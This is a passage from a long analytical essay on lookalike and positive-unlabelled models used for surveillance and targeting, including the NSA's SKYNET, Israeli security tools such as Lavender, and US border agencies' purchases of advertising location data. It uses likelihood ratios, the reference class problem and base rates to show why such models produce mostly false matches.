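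The random forest was far better, and its false positive rate of 0.18% amounts to 180 of the 100,000 random phones in the test. The extra seeds reduced that to eight phones. The weakness is on the other side of the calculation, because "half of the couriers" means three or four people. If a single courier's phone had scored differently, the false positive rate could have changed a great deal. (Applied to 55 million phones, even 0.18% comes to about 99,000.)

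The mean reciprocal rank measures how close to the top of the ranking the hidden couriers came. For each courier, the analysts divided 1 by the phone's position, so that second place gives 1/2 and tenth place 1/10, and then took the average. The extra seeds made this number slightly worse, lowering it from 1/9.9 to 1/14. With seven couriers, the average would be about 1/14 if one phone came second and the other six were far down the list. The analysts' closing slide gives the 0.008% together with a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, which is closer to the result without the extra seeds.

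The extra seeds were also less reliable than the first seven. The analysts searched an NSA database of intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in those reports and kept the ones with "interesting" travel patterns. A number can appear in such a report without belonging to a courier. And if a model trained on these seeds finds travellers, that is partly because the analysts chose seeds that travelled.

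The analysts were most encouraged that the top 500 included 21 phones the NSA was already targeting, when chance would have produced fewer than one. This shows that the ranking matched the NSA's existing suspicions far more often than chance would. It doesn't show that the 21 phones belonged to couriers, since the NSA could have been targeting them for many reasons, and for the other 479 the analysts had only the score.

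### Ahmad Zaidan

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide about him gives his ID number in a US government database of suspected terrorists, notes that he works for Al Jazeera, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Zaidan has denied belonging to either group.

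Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents* notes that Zaidan often travelled to conflict areas for his reporting. His phone probably did move like a courier's, because a journalist who covers militants has to go where they are. The model's 80 features described how a phone moved and communicated, but not why its owner was travelling. The analysts presented Zaidan's phone among their preliminary findings, and they seem to have read his place in the database as support for the model. Given his job, it could equally be a reason to doubt both the model and the database.

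How the NSA used the scores is not public. Nextgov cites a suggestion by the technology site Ars Technica that they could have helped choose targets for drone strikes, but the slides describe a trial and contain no evidence that they were used this way.

### The Israeli Security Agency's tool

Israel's internal security service, the Israeli Security Agency, used a similar model in practice in 2016. Most of what is known about it comes from *Do Algorithms Dream Up Electric Terrorists* (Ramati, 2025), a doctoral thesis based on interviews with retired agents, officials' published accounts and court files. Ramati is a lawyer who defended Palestinians in Israel's military courts, so he is not neutral, but he quotes the agency's side at length.

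The agency recorded 601 Palestinian attacks in October 2015, up from 218 in September. Many of the attackers were young people acting alone with knives. The agency was used to watching organisations and had no files on most of these attackers.

Agents first narrowed the population to men aged 16 to 25 who used social media, belonged to no organisation and lived in areas of high conflict. That left about 200,000 people. The filter also excluded some people who resembled the known attackers, since 9% of the attackers in October had been women. The seeds were the individual attackers of 2015, successful and unsuccessful, and Ramati puts the number of profiles at more than 100. This was a much easier problem than the NSA's, which involved seven seeds and 55 million phones.

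The features came from social media, phone communications, location records, cameras, older intelligence files and personal connections. Facebook activity was the most important. The model gave each person a score. Sason Elia, who ran the agency's technology division, said that anyone above a certain score was "probably a lone attacker".

Agents then decided what to do. They often just phoned the person to say they were watching, or warned the family. They could also ask the Palestinian Authority to detain the person for a few days, or send the army to make an arrest. They marked each alert as relevant or not and fed these labels back to the model. Advertisers similarly use new purchases as training data, but the agents' labels were opinions rather than records of what someone did.

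One retired agent told Ramati that most of the early alerts were irrelevant. They improved later, but the tool still produced about twenty names whether the situation was tense or calm. Meta's closest 1% also stays the same size regardless of how many people are a good match.

The agency's director at the time credited the tool with helping to stop 1,100 attacks. The retired agent explained that such totals depend on whether every warning call counts as a prevented attack. Ramati looked at 104 people whom, by his reading of the indictments, the tool had identified. The charges relied on Facebook posts. He found no weapon, witness, letter or confession pointing to a planned attack in any of the 104 files, even though about 97% of the agency's interrogations ended in a confession.

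This evidence has gaps. Ramati had to work out which indictments came from the tool, and he could not see the files of people held without trial, who may have included the more dangerous ones. A warning could also have stopped someone who had not yet made a plan. But the monthly number of attacks had already fallen to 237 by December, before the tool started in mid-January, so the fall is also weak evidence that the tool worked.

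Ramati concludes that contacting 2,000 politically active young men at random would have had much the same effect. Nobody has tried that, so this is a guess. The files suggest that the tool was good at finding young men who wrote angry posts, a much larger group than attackers.

### Unit 8200 and Lavender

In February 2023 the head of artificial intelligence at Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, publicly described another such system at a conference in Tel Aviv. The officer, whom the army identified only as Colonel Yoav, said it used "a list of previously incriminated people" to find dangerous people in seconds, a task that had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reports his claim that the unit's AI tools had helped produce 200 new targets during the fighting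 in Gaza in 2021.

Human Rights Watch examined the same presentation and found that the system used positive-unlabelled learning. The seeds were people the army already suspected of belonging to a militant group. A shop knows that its past customers bought something, but a suspect may not be a militant, and each wrong suspicion gives the model a false example to learn from.

Human Rights Watch believes that this system was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. According to Human Rights Watch, Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers set the score above which they may mark a person as a target. The full list of features it uses is unknown. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200, described a similar "target machine" whose features included ordinary behaviour, such as sharing a chat group with a suspected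 militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. People with no connection to any armed group also change phones and addresses during a war.

The Israeli army denies using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether somebody is one. It has described the tool as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". These statements are hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's presentation, unless the army means that the system only suggests names and an analyst decides who is a militant. It would then matter a great deal how much checking the analysts do, which neither the presentation nor the army's statement establishes.

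Israel also appears to have used pattern matching against Hezbollah in Lebanon. *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (Bulos, 2026) describes software that compares a person's movements with those of known threats. Bulos reports that an Israeli missile strike in February 2026 killed Ahmad Turmus, a 62-year-old liaison between Hezbollah and his village. Israel said Turmus was helping to rebuild Hezbollah's military infrastructure, while his family said his work was administrative. It is unclear whether the system selected him, or why. Vasja Badalič, a criminologist whom Bulos interviewed, warned that relatives of fighters and people working in finance or propaganda can have communication patterns like those of combatants.

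### Location data from advertising

At most one of these cases shows an agency taking data from online advertising. An anonymous specialist who had worked with defence companies told Bulos that much of the data behind the Israeli systems came from commercial platforms, mobile networks, allied agencies and spies. This is one person's account, and "commercial platforms" may not mean advertising systems.

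The evidence from the United States is much firmer. Cox (2026), in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, reported on an internal Department of Homeland Security (DHS) document showing that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, had bought location data from the advertising industry and used it to follow phones over time. Such data often comes from ordinary apps, including games, dating services and fitness trackers. Cohen and Hongo (2026), in *The Government Uses Targeted Advertising to Track Your Location*, stress that CBP bought and used the data without warrants. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, another DHS agency, has bought tools that can monitor the phones in an entire neighbourhood. About 70 members of Congress asked the DHS inspector general to investigate those purchases.

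The data leaks through real-time bidding, the automatic auction that decides which ad a person sees. Cohen (2025), in *Online Behavioral Ads Fuel the Surveillance Industry*, explains that each auction exposes information about the person to thousands of advertisers and data brokers. A company can collect this information without winning the auction. The data is easy to tie to individuals. *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (Committee to Protect Journalists, 2026) reports that a Belgian journalist got two weeks of phone locations free from an American broker, which was enough for him and his colleagues to identify people.

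CBP used this data to track phones, which, unlike lookalike modelling, requires no seed list or score. The table separates the two kinds of borrowing.

| Case | Did it use data from consumer companies? | Did it learn from a seed list? |
|---|---|---|
| Seisint, 2001 | Yes, commercial and public records | No, Asher wrote the rules |
| Torch Concepts, 2002 | Yes, JetBlue bookings and Acxiom data | No, it grouped ordinary passengers |
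| SKYNET, 2012 | No sign of it in the slides | Yes, seven couriers' phones and later others |
| Israeli Security Agency, 2016 | Facebook posts, collected through surveillance | Yes, more than 100 attackers |
| Unit 8200 and Lavender, from 2021 | Not established | Yes, suspected militants, according to Human Rights Watch |
| CBP | Yes, location data from advertising | None reported |

CBP is the only case here with a documented link to online advertising, from which it took data. Seisint and Torch used older kinds of commercial records, from before Facebook existed. The documented connection for SKYNET and the Israeli systems is that they use the same kind of method as advertisers.

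The agencies may have developed methods like the advertisers' without copying them, since anyone with a short list of known members and a large file on everyone else is likely to arrive at something similar. The SKYNET slides are nine months older than Facebook's Lookalike Audiences, and Elkan and Noto worked out their standard result on positive-unlabelled learning using protein data.

US Border Patrol may now be combining consumer data with prediction. In September 2026 Cox reported that it has "predictive policing" units, which analyse people's financial data and have local police pull over people who are not suspected of any particular crime. Seisint offered something similar in 2001. Such a unit could use hand-written rules, as Asher did, or train a model on the records of people it had caught before.

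## When resemblance is evidence of membership

SKYNET's model gave a high score to a phone that probably belonged to the journalist Ahmad Zaidan. The analysts needed to know who else travels like a courier before they could tell whether the phone's resemblance to the couriers' phones was evidence that he was one.

### Alike in what respect

Any two people resemble each other in countless ways. Two strangers may both own a spoon and live more than a mile from the sea. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar therefore means very little until someone specifies how they are similar. In one of his examples, a spectator at an airport may group suitcases by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about their owners and destinations.

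In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water with a drop of red dye. The first two look most alike because both are colourless, but for a thirsty person the first and third are more alike.

Counting shared properties might seem to give a neutral answer, but a result known as the ugly duckling theorem, due to Satosi Watanabe, rules this out. Suppose we record two facts about people, whether they rent their home and whether they have a car. There are four possible kinds of person. Using "and", "or" and "not", we can build 16 different descriptions from the two facts, one for each possible set of kinds (including the empty set). Now compare a renter with a car to two other people:

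- A renter without a car shares four descriptions with them: "rents", "rents or has a car", "rents or has no car", and the description that fits everybody.
- A homeowner without a car also shares four: "rents with a car or owns without one", "rents or has no car", "owns or has a car", and the description that fits everybody.

Every other pair of different kinds also shares exactly four descriptions. By this count a swan is as similar to a duckling as to another swan. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, shows that throwing out the odd descriptions doesn't easily avoid this result. If we keep only the most specific ones, such as "rents and has a car", then people of different kinds never share any, so they are all equally unlike one another. Blumson instead keeps all the descriptions and gives some more weight than others. Philosophers disagree about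 where the weights come from. Goodman thought importance shifted with context and interest, while David Lewis thought some properties were objectively more natural than others.

Psychologists have also found that the importance of a feature varies with the task and the context, so there is no single answer to how similar two objects are. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) quotes earlier work on this.

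The weights in a lookalike model can be set by accident. Suppose a customer placed ten orders for $5 socks and two for $100 shoes. This customer resembles the sock buyers if the shop counts orders, but the shoe buyers if it counts dollars, since the customer spent $50 on socks and $200 on shoes. A classifier has a better basis for its weights because it learns them from the data.

### The likelihood ratio

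The standard measure of how well a trait separates members from non-members is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(trait | member) / P(trait | non-member)

A ratio above 1 is evidence for membership, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

Suppose a running shop finds that 90% of its seeds own trainers, as do 60% of people who would never buy from it. It also finds that 20% of the seeds have entered a marathon, compared with 0.5% of the others. For now, assume that the seeds are typical of all buyers.

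| | Owns trainers | Has entered a marathon |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members with the trait | 90% | 20% |
| Share of non-members with the trait | 60% | 0.5% |
| Likelihood ratio if the person has the trait | 1.5 | 40 |
| Likelihood ratio if the person lacks it | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Most of the shop's buyers have never entered a marathon, so a marathon runner is not a typical buyer. But having entered one is much stronger evidence that someone is a buyer than owning trainers is, because so few non-buyers have done it. Trainers are more useful for ruling people out. Owning none is four times as common among non-buyers as among buyers, while not having entered a marathon is only weak evidence that someone isn't a buyer.

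People tend to judge whether someone belongs to a group by how well that person fits a picture of a typical member. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this habit "representativeness". A picture of a runner surely includes trainers, but it doesn't show how many other people wear them. Franklin's *The Objective Bayesian Conceptualisation of Proof and Reference Class Problems* cites their 1970s research as part of a large body of work showing that people without statistical training make systematic errors with evidence.

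The ratio also has a simple use. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, use a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, that looks like this when we apply it to membership:

odds of membership given the trait = likelihood ratio × odds of membership beforehand

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50% chance is odds of 1. A likelihood ratio of 40 always multiplies the odds of membership by 40, but membership may still be unlikely if members are rare.

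Scoring above a threshold is a trait like any other, and its likelihood ratio is the recall divided by the false positive rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 platform users, 30% of buyers and about 4.5% of non-buyers scored above the threshold, so the ratio was 6.7. For SKYNET's random forest, trained on the known couriers, the ratio is 50% / 0.18%, or about 280, and the extra seeds raise it to 6,250. Both ratios are very large, but they depend on three or four phones, and they compare couriers with random phones in Pakistan, very few of which belong to people who travel for a living.

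Ratios for different traits can be multiplied only if the traits are independent among members and among non-members. Suppose a phone has connected to many towers, been in many cities and covered a long distance, and each fact has a ratio of 10. Multiplying them gives 1,000. But if the three always occur together, they amount to one fact recorded three times, and the correct ratio is 10. Logistic regression partly allows for this overlap because it learns all the weights at once, but an investigator ticking off suspicious traits on a list may count the same evidence more than once.

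### The reference class problem

Any rate describes a group of people, and everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose fraudsters opened 200 of a bank's 100,000 card accounts in other people's names. One customer opened an account last month and has had the same phone number for ten years. How likely is it that this account is fraudulent?

| Class the customer belongs to | Accounts | Fraudulent | Rate |
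|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% |
| Opened in the last three months | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Same phone number for ten years | 40,000 | 8 | 0.02% |
| Both | 2,000 | 6 | 0.3% |
| Both, and in the customer's town | 25 | 0 | 0% |

All five rates are correct, but they give different answers for the same customer. The rate for new accounts is 50 times the rate for old phone numbers. This is the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it is also a problem for theories that don't define probability as a frequency.

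The separate rates for two classes do not determine the rate for people in both. The second and third rows alone would allow anything from zero to eight frauds among the 2,000 accounts in both classes. Franklin gives a simpler example, in which 15% of swans are black and 60% of the animals in a zoo are black, and asks how likely a swan in the zoo is to be black. If the zoo has ten swans among hundreds of animals, both percentages could be right whether all ten swans are black or none are.

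Using the narrowest class does not solve the problem, as the last row shows. If the true fraud rate among those 25 accounts were 0.3%, there would be a 93% chance of finding no fraud among them, so the bank can learn almost nothing from the zero. A class containing only this customer would have a rate of either 0% or 100%, and the bank could tell which only if it already knew whether the account was fraudulent. Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, considers a class of one inconsistent because it has lost the generality that makes it a class.

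Franklin believes that work on data mining has solved the problem, and that the right class is the one defined by the features relevant to the prediction. If the customer's town makes no difference to the risk of fraud once the bank knows the age of the account and the phone number, the bank leaves the town out of the definition. Cheng's *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009) proposes a related approach based on model selection, the part of statistics that deals with choosing between simpler and more detailed models. The bank could, for example, build one model with the town and one without, and compare their predictions on accounts it had not used to build either.

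This is a good way to choose among the rows of the table, but it cannot help with a feature that nobody recorded, which might matter more than all the recorded ones. SKYNET's 80 features, for instance, did not include the phone owner's job.

The choice of class has mattered in court. Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson's paper *Is it a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* is about Charles Shonubi, a convicted drug smuggler. The legal scholar Peter Tillers points out in *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes?* (2004) that the judge, Jack Weinstein, wanted to use data on other smugglers to decide Shonubi's punishment, not his guilt. This is a more modest use of statistics, but someone still has to decide which smugglers are comparable, and a different set could have led to a different sentence.

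Checking that scores are calibrated doesn't remove the problem either. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 10% of the people with a score of 10% are members. Suppose 1,000 people have that score, and 100 of them are members. If 80 of those members are among the 500 who rent their homes and 20 are among the 500 who own them, the chance of membership is 16% for a renter and 4% for an owner.

Calibrating the scores separately for men and women can leave the same gap, because each group can include both renters and owners. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticises the common view that calibrating scores within groups makes them mean the same thing for members of each group. People belong to many groups at once, so a score that is right on average for one of a person's groups may be wrong for another.

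### Profiles that fit the group but not each member

Philosophers call a profile distributive if it is true of every member of a group, as being unmarried is true of every bachelor. Lookalike modelling mostly produces non-distributive profiles, which are true of the group as a whole but may not be true of a given member.

A non-distributive profile may be true of no member. Goodman describes three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two of them share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Three seeds can overlap in the same way if one changes phones and travels a lot, one travels a lot and calls at night, and one calls at night and changes phones. The average seed then matches none of them, as with the shop's runners and parents.

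The usual objection to non-distributive profiles is that they can put a person in the wrong category. Allo argues in *The Epistemology of Non-distributive Profiles* that this error has received too much attention, and the unequal positions of the profiler and the person profiled too little. The two have different information, interests and perspectives, which weakens the profiled person's ability to know and understand what is happening.

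The bank's customer illustrates all three. The customer doesn't know which features raised the score or which accounts the bank compared theirs with, so they can't tell which facts about themselves would help. The bank loses money when it misses a fraud but loses little when it blocks one honest customer. The bank has only a record of the payment, while the customer knows the reason for it.

Errors still matter more than Allo's emphasis suggests, since a customer the bank had correctly classified as honest would have nothing to explain. But the inequalities affect how long an error lasts. If the bank tells a customer why it blocked the account, the customer can often clear up the mistake with a phone call, which someone on a secret list can't do.

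### Four conditions for a valid inference

Errors can arise in estimating the likelihood ratio's numerator, estimating its denominator, applying the ratio to a new person, and drawing the overall conclusion. This leads to four conditions.

The numerator is the share of members who have the trait. A model can estimate it only from the seeds, so the seeds need to be typical of the group in the features the model uses. A list of customers whose surnames begin with A to M would probably be fine. The extra SKYNET seeds were not typical, because the analysts kept the phone numbers with interesting travel patterns. Suppose 20% of all couriers travel a lot, but 90% of the seeds do because of this selection. If 2% of other people travel that much, the model would estimate a ratio of 45 when the true ratio is 10.

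The denominator should come from a measured comparison population that resembles the people the model will score. Torch Concepts used JetBlue's passengers, who were a poor guide to visitors to military bases. As Carvalhaes stresses, a classifier's output depends on the comparison group as well as on the seeds. If a platform drew its comparison examples from a different population, the same person could get a very different output, even with the same seeds.

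The comparison group is usually a sample of everybody, including members. This makes little difference if members are a small share of the people with the trait, but otherwise it makes the evidence look weaker than it is. If 2% of people would buy from the running shop, then about 0.89% of the whole population has entered a marathon, and nearly half of those entrants are buyers. Dividing 20% by 0.89% gives a ratio of 22 instead of 40.

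The third condition is that the link between trait and membership also holds in the new setting. Di Bello and colleagues imagine an area where people with previous convictions make up 1% of the population and commit 80% of the burglaries, so a previous conviction has a likelihood ratio of about 80 for burglary. But 80% is an average over all kinds of burglary. The share may be very different for daytime burglaries of wealthy homes by skilled lock-pickers, so the ratio for one of those burglaries is unknown.

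Di Bello and colleagues make the same argument about *United States v. Vue*, a 1994 case in which prosecutors accused two brothers of Hmong descent of drug offences in Minneapolis. According to police data, 95% of the city's smuggling cases involved Hmong people, who were 6% of its population. The resulting ratio of about 15 would raise a 50% probability of guilt to 93%. They reject this calculation because it shows at most that someone is more likely to commit this type of crime at some point, not that they committed the crime in question. They compare it to eyewitness testimony when nobody knows how far away the witness was or what the lighting was like.

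This argument goes too far if investigators know only where a burglary happened, since the average for the area is then the best figure they have. It is convincing when they know the case is unusual. It also applies less to lookalike modelling than to trials. Di Bello and colleagues accept that a profile can be evidence that someone commits a type of offence, and belonging to a group is closer to that than to having committed a particular crime.

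Past data alone cannot show that a link between a trait and membership will last. Goodman draws a graph on which all the points so far lie on a straight line. The next point may lie on the line too, but a curve can also pass through every earlier point and then bend away, so a point far from the line would still resemble the others in some respect. We need a reason from outside the data to prefer the line. In lookalike modelling, the best reason is usually an explanation of why members have the trait. Runners will probably keep buying shoes because shoes wear out. If fraudsters change phones because banks block their old ones, the habit will last only as long as it helps them.

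The last condition is a check that uses neither the score nor the features behind it. If a phone has a high score because it travels a lot, an analyst who looks up its location history and finds that it travels a lot has learned nothing new, so the finding has a likelihood ratio of 1. The check should also include some people with low scores. Without them, nobody can estimate how common members are among low scorers, and a model that finds only one kind of member can look excellent.

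### A buyer, a card fraudster and a reporter

The running shop meets these conditions fairly well. Its past customers are probably typical of its future buyers, unless it wants to attract a new kind of customer or most of the list came from a half-price sale. The platform can draw a comparison group from the same users it will show the ad to. The same tastes will probably still lead people to buy a few weeks later. The check is the weakest part, because the shop learns how low scorers respond only if it pays to show some of them the ad.

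The bank looking for accounts in other people's names has an excellent comparison group, since it has records of all its own accounts. It can also check an account independently of the score by contacting the person named on it, using an address or phone number from another source, and asking whether they opened it.

The link between resemblance and membership is less secure in fraud detection, because fraudsters adapt. Suppose that 20% of fraudulent accounts and 0.5% of honest ones make a small test purchase on the first day, so that these purchases are 40 times as common among fraudulent accounts. If the bank starts blocking accounts that make them, and the share of fraudulent accounts doing so drops to 2%, the ratio falls to 4. The bank can detect this change if it keeps checking a random sample of accounts, and it can retrain the model on the results. Without the random sample, the known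 fraudulent accounts it uses as seeds would come to represent only the fraudsters who still behave in the old way.

Travelling like a courier is weaker evidence that someone is a courier if we know the person is a reporter. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of phone owners who are not couriers travel often between cities where militants operate. Even if every courier did so, the likelihood ratio could not be more than 100% / 0.5%, or 200. For a known reporter the maximum is much lower, because a much larger share of reporters who are not couriers make these trips.

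| What the analysts know about the phone's owner | Share of such people who are not couriers but travel this way | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5% | 200 |
| Drives a lorry between cities | 20% | 5 |
| Reports on militants | 75% | 1.3 |

For someone known to report on militants, this travel pattern is almost worthless as evidence, and more data on couriers could not make it stronger. The ratio of 200 would be correct for a stranger's phone but not for that of Zaidan, whose employer was on the analysts' own slide. If the analysts had compared him with other reporters in the region, they would probably have found many who travelled the same way.

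The inference is still weak when judged by the other conditions. Seven couriers are too few to show whether the seeds were typical. Courier work may well have been linked to travel, but reporting also explains Zaidan's travel. His entry in the database of suspected terrorists was not an independent check if officials had based it on his travel or his meetings with militants. A useful check would be evidence of something that couriers do and reporters don't, such as carrying messages for al-Qaeda's leaders.

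## How base rates limit what a match shows

The chance that a matching phone belongs to a courier depends on how common the travel pattern is among couriers and among everyone else, and also on how many couriers there are. If there are very few, most matching phones belong to other people, even when the match is strong evidence.

### From a likelihood ratio to a probability

Bayes' theorem combines the evidence with the base rate. Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, sets it out for a diagnostic test, but it applies equally to a model that flags everyone who scores above a threshold:

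P(member | flag) = P(flag | member) × P(member) / P(flag)

The same formula holds for non-members:

P(non-member | flag) = P(flag | non-member) × P(non-member) / P(flag)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(flag) and leaves the odds form from the last section, with the flag's likelihood ratio written out in brackets:

odds of membership given a flag = (recall / false positive rate) × odds of membership beforehand

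Suppose that 1,000 of the 55 million phones in SKYNET, the NSA's search for al-Qaeda couriers, belonged to couriers (the true number is unknown). The odds that a random phone was a courier's were then about 1 to 55,000. The model trained on the known couriers had a likelihood ratio of about 280, so a match raises the odds to about 1 to 200, a probability of 0.5%.

Counting phones gives the same answer. The model flags half of the couriers, or 500, and 0.18% of the other 54,999,000 phones, or about 99,000, so only one flag in 200 is correct. With the extra seeds, the false positive rate falls to 0.008%, so the model flags about 4,400 other phones and precision rises to 10%.

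The result depends heavily on the assumed number of couriers.

| Couriers among 55 million phones | Couriers flagged | Precision at a 0.18% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.008% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Only the last row gives a list on which more than half the names are correct, and 10,000 seems far too many people to be carrying messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Finding more of the couriers would not help much either. If the model with the 0.18% rate found all 1,000 couriers instead of half, its precision would only double, to 1%.

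Card fraud is an easier problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.17% of card payments are fraudulent and that a bank's model catches half of them, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million payments, 1,700 are fraudulent, and the model flags 850 of those along with 998 honest ones, so its precision is 46%.

| | Base rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET, known couriers only | 0.0018% | 280 | 0.5% |
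| SKYNET, with extra seeds | 0.0018% | 6,250 | 10% |
| Card fraud | 0.17% | 500 | 46% |

The bank's model is much worse than the better SKYNET model at separating members from non-members, but its flags are correct more than four times as often because fraudulent payments are over 90 times as common as couriers in this example. If fraudulent payments were as rare as couriers, only about 0.9% of the bank's flags would be correct.

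### The false positive rate needed for even odds

A flag is as likely to be right as wrong when the model flags equal numbers of members and non-members:

recall × number of members = false positive rate × number of non-members

Rearranging gives the false positive rate needed:

false positive rate = recall × (number of members / number of non-members)

For the card payments, the highest acceptable false positive rate is 0.5 × 1,700 / 998,300, or about 0.085%, and the bank's model is only just above it. For 1,000 couriers, the limit is 0.5 × 1,000 / 54,999,000, or about 0.0009%, which is one false flag for every 110,000 phones. The better SKYNET model produced nearly nine times as many false flags.

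The NSA's test was too small to show that a model met this standard. The analysts used 100,000 random phones, among which a good enough model would raise about one false alarm. Even if they had seen no false alarms, the true rate could still have been 0.003%, since a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of raising none in a test of this size. At that rate, a model would flag about 1,650 innocent people's phones across the whole population, for a precision of 23%.

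The measured rates may also be too optimistic. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who objected that the assessment is worthless if the NSA tested the model on its training records. The analysts avoided this problem for the seven couriers by keeping each courier's phone out of the training data when they tested the model on it. It is unclear whether they also used a fresh 100,000 random phones for the test. If they reused phones from training, false alarms could look rarer than they are, because a random forest can memorise the phones it has trained on.

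### Meehl and Rosen's test

Psychologists encountered this problem long before anyone searched phone records. *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (Rosen, 1954) used suicide, which is rare even among psychiatric patients, to show the limits of predicting any infrequent event. The classic paper on the subject is *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955).

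Meehl and Rosen proposed that a test should lead to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that most published tests were difficult or impossible to judge because their developers almost never reported base rates.

When members are a minority, the most accurate rule based on base rates alone is to flag nobody. In the example of 1,000 platform users, that rule was more accurate than the shop's model. Compared with flagging nobody, each correct flag removes one error and each false flag adds one. The model therefore passes the test only if more than half of its flags are correct, which is also the condition for even odds. In the example with 1,000 couriers, flagging nobody gets 1,000 phones wrong, while the better SKYNET model gets about 4,900 wrong and the other about 99,500.

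The bank's model also fails Meehl and Rosen's standard, with 1,848 errors against 1,700. A bank would still use it, because letting a fraud through usually costs much more than holding up an honest payment. Applying the standard by counting errors treats the two mistakes as equally bad. An agency that considers one mistake worse can use the shop's rule for ads, and act when the chance of being right times the benefit exceeds the harm and expense of acting. These depend on the action, so a 10% chance that someone is a courier may justify reading their file but not arresting them.

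According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also noticed that their colleagues tended to mistake the share of patients with a condition who show a sign for the share of people showing the sign who have the condition. Someone who made this mistake with SKYNET would conclude that half of the flagged phones belong to couriers because the model finds half of the couriers. With the first set of seeds, that estimate would be 100 times too high.

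Ramati makes a similar mistake about the Israeli Security Agency's tool. He compared the number of attacks before and after the agency switched it on and got a p-value of 0.16, which he reads as a 16% chance that the tool had no connection with the fall in attacks. He says an agency might be encouraged by the remaining 84%. But the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had really changed. To estimate the chance that the tool worked, we would also need to know how plausible that was beforehand.

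### Lists of fixed length

A list of the highest-scoring names, like Meta's closest 1%, has the same length whether or not the population contains any members of the target group. The NSA analysts examined the top 500 phones, and they would have had 500 to examine even if there had been no couriers in Pakistan. If a population contains one attacker, a list of 20 names from it can't have a precision above 5%, however good the ranking is.

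A retired agent recalled that the Israeli tool gave about twenty names in tense and calm periods alike, so it may have had this problem. The simplest explanation is that it listed a fixed number of people, but a fixed threshold could produce almost the same pattern if nearly everyone above it were harmless. Suppose 20 harmless men among the 200,000 in the agency's pool write posts that put them over the threshold. In a calm period with no attackers, the list has 20 names. In a tense period with ten attackers, of whom the tool finds five, it has 25. The share of attackers on the list rises from zero to 20%, but the list grows by only five names.

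In either case, the number of names is almost useless for judging the level of danger. An agency that can follow up twenty names a day also has little reason to notice this, because the list always gives its staff a full day's work.

One remedy is to flag only people whose estimated probability of membership is high enough, even if that means flagging no one. This requires an estimate of how many members there are, which investigators cannot get from a seed list and unlabelled people alone. A simpler remedy is to have them check some randomly chosen people along with the flagged ones, without knowing which are which. If they find as much cause for concern among the random people as among the flagged, the ranking is not helping.

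### The case against searching for terrorists

Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, give the best-known argument that pattern searches cannot find terrorists. Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They accept that such searches work for marketing and detecting card fraud, where companies learn from many thousands of known cases a year. Major terrorist incidents happen only once or twice every few years, and each is planned differently, so they believe there is no pattern to learn.

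They also reject the alternative of flagging anyone unusual, which is roughly what Torch Concepts planned to do with JetBlue's passengers. Terrorists could defeat such a system by behaving normally, so it could do worse than a random search.

Their other main argument concerns false positives, which they explain with a medical test. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects 99% of cases and wrongly reports the disease in 1% of healthy people. Testing 300 million Americans would find 297,000 cases and send nearly 3 million healthy people for a biopsy. If a search for terrorists wrongly flagged 1% of the population, the government would have to investigate 3 million people, taking investigators away from better leads.

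Schneier (2003) had made the same point about the JetBlue project in *Terror Profiles by Computers Are Ineffective*, arguing that harmless people vastly outnumber terrorists and so will always supply most of the matches. He illustrated this with a mock proposal to put all former soldiers on a government watch list, because Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, and John Allen Muhammad, one of the men accused of the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, had both served in the military. Even if veterans were more likely than other people to become terrorists, almost everyone on that list would be harmless.

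Jonas and Harper's example of a failed search is Seisint's terrorism score. They report that Hank Asher listed the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, five of whom were among the hijackers. They call this a false positive rate of more than 99%, but that is the share of the list that was wrong. If Asher searched the whole file of 450 million individuals, the false positive rate was only about 0.0003%, even though almost everyone on the list was wrongly flagged.

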